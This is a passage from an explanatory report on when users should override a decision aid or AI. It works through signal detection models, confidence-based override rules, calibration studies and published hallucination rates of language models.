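The accuracy of the pair follows from the two criteria. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, an online supplement to *Leaving money on the table* (2025), sets out the steps. The signal curve peaks at +1, so 99.0% of signals give the user evidence above −1.32 and 37.5% give evidence above +1.32. The aid reports 93.3% of signals and misses 6.7%, so

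hit rate = 0.933 × 0.990 + 0.067 × 0.375 = 0.949

The same steps for non-signals give a false-alarm rate of 0.051. The pair therefore has a d' of 3.27 and is right 94.9% of the time.

In 10,000 cases, a user judging alone would disagree with the aid about 2,040 times. With the best criteria, the user overrides the aid in only about 345 of those cases, or one in six. About 250 of these overrides (72%) are right and 95 are wrong, which raises the number of correct decisions from 9,332 to 9,487. The user still accepts more than 400 of the aid's 668 errors because the evidence against the aid in those cases is too weak to justify an override.

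For the 90% aid and the 80% user in the running example, the best criteria are −1.31 and +1.31. Over 1,000 cases, the user overrides the aid about 46 times and is right in 32 of those, which raises the number of correct decisions from 900 to 918.

### Sharing graded evidence

A yes-or-no verdict doesn't show how strong the aid's evidence was. In the worked example, evidence 0.1 standard deviations above the aid's midpoint barely favors a signal, with a likelihood ratio of only 1.35. At 1.5 standard deviations, the typical strength for a signal, the ratio is 90. The user sees the same "yes" in both cases and has to treat it as having a likelihood ratio of 14.

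If the aid shows the strength of its evidence, the user can do better. Bartlett and McCarley describe the best method, optimal weighting, in which the user adds up the two strengths of evidence after multiplying each by its owner's d'. Here the user should report a signal when

2 × user's evidence + 3 × aid's evidence > 0

When the aid is at 0.1, the user should override if their own evidence is below −0.15. When the aid is at 1.5, it would have to be below −2.25. If the two sources are independent, the combined d' is

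d' of the pair = √(d' of user² + d' of aid²)

which is √(4 + 9), or 3.61, and gives an accuracy of 96.4%. (The archived manuscript of Bartlett and McCarley's paper omits the squares. Without them the result would be 2.24, worse than the aid alone.)

| | d' | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| User alone | 2 | 84.1% |
| Aid alone | 3 | 93.3% |
| Best use of the aid's verdict | 3.27 | 94.9% |
| Best use of the aid's graded evidence | 3.61 | 96.4% |

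Graded evidence thus doubles what the user can add to this aid, from about 1.5 percentage points to 3.

Weighting the two judges equally is simpler and loses little accuracy if their sensitivities are not too different. In this example it gives a d' of (2 + 3)/√2, or 3.54, and an accuracy of 96.1%. But if the user's d' were only 1, equal weighting would give the pair an accuracy of 92.1%, lower than that of the aid alone.

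### Why similar partners gain most

Meyer and Kuchar calculated the best d' that a user can reach with a yes-or-no aid for many combinations of user and aid skill. The next table converts three of their results into accuracies, assuming that the user has a d' of 1 and that half of the cases contain signals. The last column applies the formula for graded evidence.

| Aid's d' | Aid alone | User alone | Best use of verdict | Best use of graded evidence |
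|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 69% | 70.5% | 71% |
| 1 | 69% | 69% | 74% | 76% |
| 2 | 84% | 69% | 85% | 87% |

The user and aid together improve most on the better of the two when both are equally good. A weak aid's verdict moves the user's criterion so little that it changes few decisions. With a strong aid, the user seldom has strong enough evidence to outweigh the verdict. The user in the last row should override in only about 3% of cases and would be right in 60% of those, so the gain is less than one percentage point. With an equally good aid, the user should override in 18% of cases and would be right in 64% of them.

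To save designers the full calculation, Meyer and Kuchar offer an approximation:

d' of the pair ≈ √(d' of user² + d' of aid² − 0.3 × d' of user × d' of aid)

This is the formula for graded evidence minus a term for what the yes-or-no format loses. The 0.3 was chosen to fit computed values, which it does closely. In the worked example, though, the approximation gives 3.35, or 95.3%, which overstates the user's contribution by about a quarter. It also fails for very unequal pairs. If one member's d' is less than 0.3 times the other's, the approximation falls below the better member's d', although an ideal user could always match the better member by ignoring the worse one.

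Meyer and Kuchar also set the aid's cutoff to maximize the joint performance of user and aid, so the approximation describes an aid tuned for its user. Aids in use are often tuned to perform well alone, and Sorkin and Woods found that this setting is not the best for the pair.

### How far apart the two criteria should be

The distance between the user's two criteria shows how much weight the user gives the aid. Someone who ignores the aid has one criterion for all cases, and someone who always follows it has two that are infinitely far apart.

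On the scale of ln(β), Meyer and Kuchar show, the best distance depends only on the aid. The reason is visible when β is split into its parts:

ln(β) after "signal" = ln(odds against a signal) + ln(cost ratio) + ln(F/H)

ln(β) after "no signal" = ln(odds against a signal) + ln(cost ratio) + ln[(1 − F)/(1 − H)]

H and F are the aid's hit and false-alarm rates. The base rate and the costs appear in both lines, so subtracting one line from the other cancels them. Changing either shifts both criteria equally. If a miss became four times as bad as a false alarm in the worked example, the criteria would move from −1.32 and +1.32 to −2.01 and +0.63, still 2.64 apart.

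The user's skill affects where the criteria fall on the evidence scale, because the formula divides ln(β) by the user's d'. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, calculated the best distance between the two criteria for students judging whether factory items were defective. With an aid whose d' was 1, the criteria should be 1.6 standard deviations apart for a user with a d' of 1, but only 0.7 apart for a user with a d' of 2.3. A less skilled user needs more extreme evidence to reach the same odds, so they should move the criterion further.

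An aid's alarm and its silence can shift the user's criterion by different amounts. One of Douer and Meyer's aids had a good d' of 2.3 but a cutoff so low that it flagged 65% of intact items along with 99.6% of defective ones. For a user with a d' of 1, its alarm should lower the criterion by only about 0.4, whereas its silence should raise it by about 4.5. The user should almost never override the silence but has to judge the flagged items largely alone. Douer and Meyer measure the user's share of the decision by the uncertainty that remains about the user's choice once the aid's verdict is known. For an ideal user, that share is 73% with this aid and 12% with an equally discriminating aid whose cutoff suits the user's costs.

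### Too much or too little weight

Users who move their criterion by the wrong amount can do worse than the better of the two, user or aid, would do alone. Meyer and Kuchar examined this by varying the gap between the user's two criteria as a multiple of the best gap. The next table repeats this analysis for a user with a d' of 2 and three aids, again with equal base rates and costs.

| Gap between criteria | Weak aid (d' = 1) | Equal aid (d' = 2) | Strong aid (d' = 3) |
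|---|---|---|---|
| None (user ignores the aid) | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Half the best gap | 85.5% | 89.0% | 93.0% |
| Best gap | 86.0% | 90.3% | 94.9% |
| Twice the best gap | 84.5% | 87.8% | 93.6% |
| Four times the best gap | 77.2% | 84.3% | 93.3% |
| Infinite (user always follows) | 69.1% | 84.1% | 93.3% |

With the strong aid, the main risk is giving it too little weight. A user who moves the criterion half as far as they should is right 93.0% of the time, slightly less often than the aid alone. Too much weight wastes the user's contribution, but accuracy never falls below the aid's. Too much weight is the greater risk with the weak aid. Too little forfeits a small gain, but a user who sets the gap between the two criteria at four times its best size does seven percentage points worse than alone. Weighting errors matter least when the aid is as good as the user, because any gap makes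 the pair more accurate than either would be alone.

A designer who cannot predict how much weight users will give an aid therefore risks most when the users and the aid are badly matched in sensitivity. Douer and Meyer's less skilled participants, for instance, had a d' of 1 and used an aid with a d' of 2.3. They set their criteria only about half as far apart as they should have and reached a d' of 2.0, so they would have done better to follow the aid every time.

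### Where real tasks depart from the model

The model's ideal user knows the base rate, the costs, the aid's hit and false-alarm rates, and their own d'. Few real users know all of these. Meyer and Kuchar also make several assumptions about the task.

The model's most doubtful assumption is that the aid's information and the user's are independent given the true state of the case. Meyer and Kuchar accept that this is often false, so their estimates of the maximum benefit are probably too high. When the aid and the user share evidence, the user should also move the criterion by a different amount than the formula gives.

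The model also assumes bell curves of equal width. *Form of Empirical ROCs in Discrimination and Diagnostic Tasks* (Swets, 1986) collected curves from psychology laboratories and several fields of practical diagnosis, showing how hit rates rise with false-alarm rates as a judge's criterion moves. On suitably scaled axes the curves were nearly straight, as bell-shaped evidence implies, but their slopes varied. Equal widths would always give a slope of 1. If the evidence varies more for signal cases than for others, both unusually low and unusually high evidence can indicate a signal, so no single criterion is best.

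The model also assumes that cases are independent over time. On a production line, a worn part may spoil many products in a row, so a worker who has just found one fault should lower the criterion for the next item, whatever the aid reports. The model further assumes that the costs are the same for the user as for the organisation and don't depend on what the aid reported. If an operator expects more blame for missing a signal after an alarm than after silence, the model leaves out one of the operator's reasons for following alarms.

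The model also assumes that the aid's verdict moves only the user's criterion and leaves their evidence unchanged, but an alarm may make people look harder. Meyer and Kuchar mention an experiment by Papastavrou and Lehto in which people's ability to tell signals from noise seemed to depend on whether there had been an alert. Very reliable aids may change the process in another way. *Automated decision aids* analysed choices and response times with a model in which evidence builds up until it triggers a decision. With an unreliable aid, people treated the advice mainly as guidance on how to weigh their own evidence. With a highly reliable one, the advice itself counted as evidence, and more so for people who trusted the aid more.

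Real users' decisions can depend on whether they see the aid's verdict before or after examining the case themselves, although an ideal user would reach the same odds either way. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people who saw an incorrect mark from the aid were more reluctant to report a cancer when marks appeared automatically than when the aid was used only for confirmation.

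Some of these departures may have little effect on how well the model predicts overall accuracy. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) tested a related signal-detection model on two sets of image-labelling data, and the model's predictions of team accuracy were off by an average of only 2.1 and 2.6 percentage points.

People's answers shift towards the aid's verdict, usually by less than the model recommends, but this doesn't prove that they move a criterion. Bartlett and McCarley point out that any strategy of often agreeing with the aid would produce such a shift. If the user in the worked example copied the aid in a random half of cases and judged the rest alone, their hit and false-alarm rates after a "yes" from the aid would imply a criterion of about −0.8, as if they had moved it 60% of the way to the best position. But a user who really had criteria of −0.8 after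 a "yes" and +0.8 after a "no" would be right 93.9% of the time, compared with 88.7% for the copier.

Shifting the criterion and copying the aid produce different data, because copying makes the user look worse at telling signals from noise within the cases the aid flags. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) compared the two strategies in two experiments in which people classified numerical readings at two levels of difficulty. The best fit was a mixture in which people shifted their criterion on some trials and deferred to the aid on others. If that is right, telling users to give the aid more weight might only make them copy it more often. Under the contingent criterion model, they should instead keep judging each case and require stronger evidence before they override the aid.

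## The user's confidence as a guide to when to override

The contingent criterion model treats the strength of the user's evidence as a number, but real users only have a feeling of how sure they are. Suppose they can express that feeling as an accurate probability, their errors are independent of the aid's, and both kinds of error are equally bad. Then they should override the aid when their confidence in their own answer is higher than the aid's accuracy on such cases.

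The rule follows from replacing the user's average accuracy with their confidence in this case in the odds formula for disagreements. The aid is more likely to be wrong than right whenever that confidence is higher than the aid's accuracy.

Suppose the user in the running example feels sure in 60% of cases and is right in 95% of those. In the rest the user feels unsure and is right 57.5% of the time, which makes the average 80%. Over 1,000 cases, the disagreements with the 90% aid divide up like this:

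| | User sure | User unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 600 | 400 |
| User right | 570 | 230 |
| Disagreements | 84 | 176 |
| Aid wrong when they disagree | 57 (68%) | 23 (13%) |

A user who overrides the aid only when sure makes 57 correct overrides and 27 mistaken ones, which raises the number of correct decisions from 900 to 930. But if the user is no more accurate when sure than when unsure, they are right in only 80% of the 600 cases where they feel sure. The same policy then produces 48 correct overrides and 108 mistaken ones, and the total falls to 840, which is 60 fewer than if the user always followed the aid.

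Feeling sure because a case is easy is no reason to override the aid, since the aid is probably also more accurate on easy cases. In the earlier example of clear and murky scans, the user was right on 95% of the clear scans and the aid on 99%. A user who feels sure whenever a scan is clear, and overrides the aid on those scans, gets 88% of all cases right.

The user's confidence should already take the base rate into account. If 1% of cases contain a signal, the user in the running example who sees nothing should be 99.7% sure that there is no signal, and should therefore override the aid's alarm. If an aid makes one kind of error more often than the other, the user should not compare their confidence with its overall accuracy. An aid with a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 45% raises many false alarms, so the user should override an alarm when more than 68% sure that there is no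 signal, but should be more than 92% sure that there is one before overriding the aid's silence.

### Calibration and metacognitive sensitivity

Users need two separate abilities to apply the rule. Calibration means that their stated confidence matches their accuracy, and metacognitive sensitivity means that they state higher confidence when they are right than when they are wrong. The next table compares five users who are each right 80% of the time and apply the rule to the aid that is right 90% of the time.

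| User | Stated confidence, sure / unsure | Actual accuracy, sure / unsure | Correct decisions in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% / 57.5% | 95% / 57.5% | 930 |
| B | 99% / 92% | 95% / 57.5% | 800 |
| C | 85% / 52% | 95% / 57.5% | 900 |
| D | 80% / 80% | 80% / 80% | 900 |
| E | 95% / 57.5% | 80% / 80% | 840 |

Users A, B and C are equally good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. But B is overconfident enough to override the aid in every disagreement, and C is underconfident enough never to override it. D is perfectly calibrated but has no idea which of their answers are wrong, so D can only follow the aid. E's average confidence is 80%, the same as E's accuracy, so comparing only the averages would reveal no problem.

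B's problem is the easiest to correct. Anyone who knows B's record can translate "99%" into 95% and "92%" into 57.5%, and B will then do as well as A. No translation can help D or E, because their confidence contains no information about which answers are right.

*How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) explains how to measure sensitivity separately from calibration. The method treats confidence as a signal that an answer is right. The hit rate is the share of right answers that the person gave with high confidence, and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong answers given with high confidence. For user A, these are 71% and 15%. If people rate their confidence on a scale, each point can serve as the cutoff for "high", and plotting the two rates at each cutoff gives a curve.

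The area under this curve is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 if confidence does not help tell right answers from wrong ones and 1 if it separates them perfectly. For A, B and C it is 0.78. A general habit of giving high or low ratings does not affect the area, but does affect a simple correlation between confidence and accuracy.

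The area depends on how hard the task is. Someone who is guessing cannot tell their right answers from their wrong ones, because the right ones are luck. Fleming and Lau therefore prefer meta-d', which is the d' at which an ideal judge's confidence would separate right answers from wrong ones as well as the person's confidence does. Dividing meta-d' by the person's actual d' gives their metacognitive efficiency. A value of 0.7 means that 30% of the evidence behind the person's decisions is lost when they judge their confidence.

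User A has a meta-d' of about 2.5 and a d' of 1.68, so their efficiency is about 1.5, above the supposed ideal of 1. This is possible because the measure assumes that all cases are about equally hard. If they were, a user with a d' of 1.68 who felt sure in 60% of cases could be right in only about 90% of those, and would gain almost nothing by overriding the aid. Such a user would do best to override only in the third of cases where they felt most sure. They would be right in 95% of these and reach 918 correct decisions, the same as in the contingent criterion model.

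### Overconfidence and calibration feedback

Experiments suggest that many people resemble B but are much less able to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect* (Sieck and Arkes, 2005) reports three experiments with 337 people in total. Participants played a lawyer predicting whether potential jurors, who were real survey respondents, supported a terminally ill patient's right to end their own life. They saw five facts about each juror, such as age and religious attendance. Most could also click a button to see a statistical equation's prediction, which was right for 74% of new cases.

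In the first experiment, participants without the equation were right about 61% of the time, and those who could consult it were right 65% of the time. Both groups reported an average confidence of about 76%. The instructions had put the equation's accuracy at roughly 77%, so by their own estimate participants had little to gain from it. Those who could consult it looked at its prediction in fewer than half of the cases. Participants' confidence was only 3 to 7 percentage points higher when they were right than when they were wrong.

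Afterwards, participants estimated how often they had been right when they disagreed with the equation. Those who had learned the correct answer after each of 120 practice cases estimated 49%, and those without this feedback estimated 61%. Both groups had been right about a quarter of the time. They would have been right about a third of the time if their errors had been independent of the equation's, but they used the same five facts as the equation and so probably shared many of its errors.

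In the second experiment, Sieck and Arkes showed some participants a graph comparing their average confidence with their accuracy, but the graph had no effect. In the third, some participants also had to answer questions about their graph from memory, including how far they should adjust their confidence. This group then looked at the equation's prediction in 68% of cases and was right 68% of the time. The control group looked at it in 48% of cases and was right 64% of the time.

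The feedback apparently led people to use the equation more without improving their judgment of when to ignore it. In both groups, confidence was still only 5 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones. With so little sensitivity, people would have done better to follow the equation every time.

Expertise can make the problem worse. Sieck and Arkes describe a 1986 experiment in which people guessed which of three baseball players had won an award. They were given a simple rule that was right about 75% of the time. People who knew more about baseball were more confident, used the rule less and did worse than people who knew less. The same tendency appears with AI. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites an experiment by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju with 249 people, in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI advice they should have accepted.

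Cau and Spano (2025), in *Beyond Awareness*, also found widespread overconfidence. In their first study, 128 people each made 20 predictions about whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Average confidence was more than five points above accuracy for 116 of them and more than five points below it for one. With only 20 answers each, about half of perfectly calibrated people would land outside that five-point band by luck, but roughly as many below it as above.

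In the second study, 159 people received feedback on their accuracy and confidence after each of 20 predictions, followed by a summary. Then 53 of them made 20 more predictions without AI. They were right 60% of the time, compared with 62% before, and 44 were overconfident, compared with 42 before. According to Cau and Spano, immediate feedback did improve both people's calibration and their accuracy with an AI aid in an earlier set of studies, *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), but better calibration was not enough to make them rely on the aid appropriately.

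### Explanations and the decision to delegate

Another way to correct overconfidence is to show people how the aid reasons. *Knowing (Not) to Know*, published in *Information Systems Research*, tested this with professionals who chose, case by case, whether to make a prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI. They chose without seeing the AI's answer, so it could not influence their confidence.

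In the first experiment, 149 German estate agents predicted the listing prices of four flats. One group first saw charts of how features such as living space affected the AI's predictions. A prediction counted as correct if it was within 10% of the listing price, and the agents were correct much less often than they expected.

| | Without charts | With charts |
|---|---|---|
| Expected accuracy | 54% | 44% |
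| Actual accuracy | 11% | 14% |
| Cases delegated | 41% | 54% |
| Average error, including delegated cases | €335,000 | €184,000 |

The difference in actual accuracy was not statistically significant, so the charts seem to have lowered the agents' confidence without improving their skill. The average error would have been about €114,000 if the AI had made every prediction, and €92,000 if the better predictor had handled each flat.

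The agents did not follow the confidence rule even by their own estimates. On average, they expected the AI to be about 16 points more accurate than themselves, yet those who saw no charts kept 59% of the cases for themselves. *Knowing (Not) to Know* suggests this is because people mainly ask whether they are good enough to do a task, not whether the AI would do it better. If so, a user can be perfectly calibrated and still override too often.

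The second experiment also tested metacognitive sensitivity. Its 200 participants, who worked in finance and insurance, predicted whether borrowers had repaid loans. The researchers had used an earlier group to identify which loans were easy or hard to judge. The charts reduced average overconfidence from 11.8 points to 4.2 and raised accuracy, including delegated cases, from 63.2% to 66%.

| | Accuracy of earlier group | Confidence without charts | Confidence with charts |
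|---|---|---|---|
| Easy loans | 80.5% | 69.8% | 66.2% |
| Hard loans | 46.2% | 67.5% | 61.0% |

Confidence fell more for the hard loans, as better sensitivity requires. But the confidence gap between easy and hard loans grew only from about 2 points to 5, while the accuracy gap was 34. Most of the improvement was in calibration, which improves with almost anything that makes overconfident people doubt themselves. The effect appeared only when the AI's reasoning differed from the participant's own. According to the paper, an explanation based on a false pattern could lower people's confidence where they were right.

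### How advice changes confidence

When people see an aid's answer before judging their own confidence, the aid can make them more confident without making them more accurate. The film-trivia experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues show an extreme case, because the AI was almost always wrong. In the study that measured confidence, the results without money at stake were:

| | Average confidence (0–100) | Correct answers | Declined to answer |
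|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 30 | 28% | 17% |
| With AI available | 76 | 10% | 1% |

People without the AI were almost perfectly calibrated on average. Those with it were more than twice as confident and about a third as accurate. Since access to the AI lowered the number of correct answers, they must have given up some answers they would have got right alone.

The share of people declining to answer also fell in the other four studies. In the first two, which involved no money, it fell from 36% to 6% and from 44% to 3%. In the last, where the AI's answer appeared automatically, it fell from 35% to 1% when no money was at stake. The advice therefore affected people even when they had not asked for it.

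These experiments show that a fluent answer can raise a person's confidence even when they have no good reason to believe it. They do not show how people respond to an accurate aid. If the AI had been correct 90% of the time, people would have been right to stop saying "I don't know", and a confidence of 76 would have been too low.

The effect is less clear in tasks where people write something longer. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) asked people to plan events such as a camping trip and to rate their confidence before and after each plan. In the first study, 200 participants could request a plan that ChatGPT had written and from which the researchers had secretly removed an important step. They requested it for 81% of events, more often when they had little confidence in themselves. People who requested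 it wrote plans about twice as complete as those of people who declined it, but fewer of their plans included the missing step (15% against 30%).

Among people who took the advice, those who had been more confident in themselves wrote slightly less complete plans. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that the AI's output disrupts people's insight into their own performance. But people chose whether to take the advice, so those who took it may already have differed from those who didn't. In the second study, the researchers randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or not. More confident people wrote more complete plans in this study, and advice did not significantly change that relationship.

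Colombatto and colleagues also conclude from the second study, on weak evidence, that advice boosts self-confidence. They base this on a slightly weaker link between confidence before and after the task among people who had received advice. Average self-confidence after the task did not differ between the groups, and the advice did not affect people's confidence when they later planned another event without it.

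### Answering before seeing the advice

The confidence rule compares the aid's accuracy with the user's confidence before they take the aid's answer into account. Once they have taken it into account, they should compare their confidence with 50% instead. Suppose user A is 95% sure that a scan is clear, and the 90% accurate aid then reports a tumour. An ideal user would now be 68% sure that the scan is clear and should override the aid, because 68% is more than 50%. If they compared 68% with the aid's 90%, they would count its advice twice and wrongly follow it.

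People who see the advice first may never form an independent judgement to compare with it. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries of a product influenced people's ratings more when they appeared before other users' reviews than after them. The reviews' influence showed no such order effect. The experiment measured opinions, so it does not show which order leads to more accurate judgements.

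People who answer first are still influenced by the aid. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) compared people's final estimates in a pathology task with their own independent estimates and the AI's. In their final estimates, people gave a weight of 0.57 to their own estimate and 0.41 to the AI's. Under time pressure, the weights were almost equal. Giving advice a large weight can be reasonable, but people moved towards the AI's estimate whether or not it was better than their own.

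In the second study by Cau and Spano, another third of the participants gave an answer and a confidence rating, saw the AI's answer with its confidence, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 63% in the practice phase to 70%, and their calibration was better after they saw the advice. But the AI alone was right 75% of the time. Among the participants who had been overconfident in practice, final answers matched the AI's in 88% of cases and were wrong in 86% of the cases the AI got wrong. When these participants had first disagreed with the AI, they sided with the more confident party only 57% of the time. Their better calibration seems to have come mostly from adopting the AI's answers and confidence.

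The remaining participants had an aid adapted to their own calibration. It usually showed its answer immediately when its confidence was high and had most users answer first when its confidence was low. These participants were right 67% of the time, not significantly different from the 70% for those who always answered first. The comparison does not isolate the effect of answering first, because the adapted aid also changed other things and gave some people no advice.

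A user's prior answers are still worth recording even if the user then gives in to the aid. They show how often this user is right at each level of confidence, which lets someone correct for overconfidence like B's. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) proposes going further and not showing people the advice at all. The person and the AI answer separately, and if they disagree, a second person can break the tie. This keeps the human judgements independent of the AI's answer, but the first person has no chance to reconsider a case they may have misread.

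## The aid's stated confidence as a guide to when to override

Some aids report a confidence with each recommendation, for example a 98% chance that a scan is clear. If that figure is accurate, it should replace the aid's average accuracy in the confidence rule. The user should override when their confidence in their own answer is higher than the aid's reported confidence. As before, this assumes that the user and the aid err independently and that both kinds of error are equally bad.

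Suppose the aid in the running example has high confidence in 750 of 1,000 cases and is right in 98% of them. In the other 250, it has low confidence and is right in 66%, so its overall accuracy is still 90%. The user is right 80% of the time in both groups.

| | Aid's confidence high | Aid's confidence low |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 750 | 250 |
| Aid right | 735 | 165 |
| Disagreements | 159 | 101 |
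| Aid wrong when they disagree | 12 (8%) | 68 (67%) |

A user who overrides only when the aid's confidence is low makes 68 correct overrides and 33 mistaken ones, for a total of 935 correct decisions instead of 900. User A, who was right in 95% of the cases where they felt sure, can raise the total to about 943 by overriding only when they feel sure and the aid's confidence is low.

The user has to know how often the aid is right at each confidence level it displays. If this aid displayed "99%" for the first group and "90%" for the second, a user who believed both figures would never override it and would get 900 right. A user who had learned that the aid is right only 66% of the time when it displays "90%" would get 935.

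Comparing the two confidences can also mislead if signals are much rarer or much more common than non-signals, because both figures include the base rate. In the earlier invented X-ray case, the AI gave a 70% chance that nothing was there, so it was more confident than the undecided radiologist. But its 30% estimate for an abnormality was three times the base rate, so if that estimate rested on separate evidence, it should have made the radiologist more suspicious.

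### The switch point

Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, work out how much a user can gain from an aid's confidence. They assume that the aid's confidence, measured in log odds, is normally distributed with the same spread whether the aid is right or wrong, but with a higher mean when it is right. The distance between the two means in standard deviations, d, measures the aid's metacognitive sensitivity and can be converted into the area-under-the-curve measure described earlier for users.

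The higher the aid's confidence, the more likely it is to be right. At some level of confidence, the switch point, its chance of being right equals the user's. Below that point the user should keep their own answer, and above it they should take the aid's. Measured in standard deviations from the midpoint between the two curves, the switch point is

x = [ln(h / (1 − h)) − ln(a / (1 − a))] / d

where a is the aid's average accuracy and h is the user's. If the two are equally accurate, the switch point is at the midpoint. A more accurate aid moves it to the left, so that the user keeps their own answer less often. The accuracy of the pair is then

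a × [1 − Φ(x − d/2)] + h × [a × Φ(x − d/2) + (1 − a) × Φ(x + d/2)]

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. The first term covers the cases where the user takes the aid's answer and it is right. The second covers those where the user keeps their own.

If an aid is right 66% of the time with an area under the curve of 0.89 (a d of 1.73), and its user is right 53% of the time, the switch point is −0.31. In 1,000 cases, the aid's confidence falls below that point for about 79 of its 660 right answers and 241 of its 340 wrong ones. The user decides those 320 cases and gets 170 right, where the aid would have got 79. The aid is right in 581 of the other 680, so the total is 751, or 75%, compared with 66% for always following the aid.

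The formula depends on the distance between the two curves but not on their positions. An overconfident aid is therefore as useful as a calibrated one to a user who knows how to correct for its overconfidence. Designers can also correct calibration after training, but Li and Steyvers note that improving sensitivity usually requires changing the model or its training.

A less accurate aid can therefore lead to more correct decisions. In the running example, if neither the aid's confidence nor the user's indicates whether their answers are right, the user makes at most 900 correct decisions. The same user makes 918 with an aid that is right only 85% of the time but whose confidence has an area under the curve of 0.9. This advantage disappears when the user is close to guessing, because knowing that the aid is probably wrong doesn't help a user who has no better answer.

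### An experiment with five aids

Li and Steyvers tested these predictions on 110 people recruited online. In each of 100 trials, participants watched a three-second animation of falling dots in four colours and chose the most common colour, which had 150 dots while the others had 100 each. They gave an answer and rated their confidence, saw an aid's answer and confidence, and could then revise their own. They learned the correct colour after each trial. Each participant had one of five aids, four of which were equally accurate.

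The predictions in this table come from applying the formula to each group's average accuracy before advice.

| Aid's accuracy | Aid's area under the curve | Users before advice | Predicted after advice | Actual after advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 66% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 71% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 75% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 82% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

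Among the four equally accurate aids, the more sensitive the aid was, the better users did and the more of them outperformed both the aid and their own unaided answers. The aid in the last row was slightly less accurate than its users, yet it raised their accuracy by 21 points because they could tell from its confidence almost exactly when to ignore it. They did significantly better than users of the first three aids, all of which were right more often.

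People came close to the formula, but it is a lenient benchmark because it assumes the user is equally confident in every case. Someone who also uses their own varying confidence can beat it, as the first group did by a point. Li and Steyvers have a second formula for users whose confidence varies. With only 21 to 23 people per aid, the shortfalls of two to four points are hard to tell from chance.

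Both formulas describe an ideal observer, who is perfectly calibrated, knows how often the aid is right at each level of confidence, and combines this information correctly. Feedback after every trial gave the participants an unusually good chance to learn what the aid's confidence meant, whereas a radiologist may wait years to learn whether an alert was right. Without such practice, people may use the aid's confidence figures badly, as Cau and Spano's overconfident participants did.

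### How well language models signal their errors

An experimenter can set the area under the curve at 0.99, but language models vary widely in sensitivity. Li and Steyvers measured accuracy and sensitivity for 102 variants of open models on multiple-choice tests, taking confidence from the probabilities that the models assigned to each option. On a reading-comprehension test, accuracy and sensitivity correlated at 0.84, so confidence was usually a better guide to errors in the more accurate models, though it was also a good guide in some inaccurate ones. These models were from the Llama 2 generation, and newer ones have long since surpassed them.

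A chatbot's user normally sees only what it writes, which may include a stated confidence. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* compared such statements with people's confidence in their own answers. The models were better than people at separating right answers from wrong ones in 10 of 28 comparisons, about equal in 14 and worse in 4. The comparison with people sets a low standard, because in three of the five studies neither people nor models could separate them well. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* reports that the tasks included trivia, predicting American football games and a drawing game, and that both people's and models' predictions of their own results tended to be too high.

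Users must also read the aid's confidence correctly. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, distinguish two ways they can misread it. The calibration gap is the difference between a model's confidence in an answer and people's confidence in it. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well each of these separates right answers from wrong ones. When people saw the models' ordinary explanations, they overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

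Both gaps narrowed when the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence. The model's internal confidence therefore contains some information that users need and that the original explanations left out. Steyvers thinks developers could train models to give explanations that reflect their internal confidence (UC Irvine, 2025).

### When the aid guesses

An aid can also signal low confidence by declining to answer. How much its answers are worth then depends on how readily it declines. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions on many topics and publishes a "hallucination rate", which is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it fails to answer correctly. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's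 Claude Opus 5.5.

A user deciding whether to override the aid instead needs to know what share of the answers it gave were wrong. This share can be calculated from the published scores, because the test's main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

| Out of 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined | Share of answers given that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
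| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 21% |

Suppose a user is 85% sure of an answer to one of these questions, and the aid gives a different answer without expressing doubt. The user should follow either Gemini model, whose answers are right at least 93% of the time, but should override Opus 5.5, whose answers are right 79% of the time. A user who knows nothing about the subject might still prefer Opus 5.5, because it gets the most questions right, if a wrong answer does no more harm than no answer.

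These error rates come from a hard test, and everyday questions should produce fewer mistakes. A hallucination rate of 50% does not mean that half of a model's answers are wrong, just as a hit rate of 90% does not mean that 90% of alarms are right.

What a user learns about one model may not hold for its successor. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had fallen from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Two months later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. A user who had learned to discount GPT-5.6 Sol would override its successors too often, while one who switched from Gemini 4 Argon to GPT-6.2 Astra would probably not override often enough.

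### When accurate confidence still misleads

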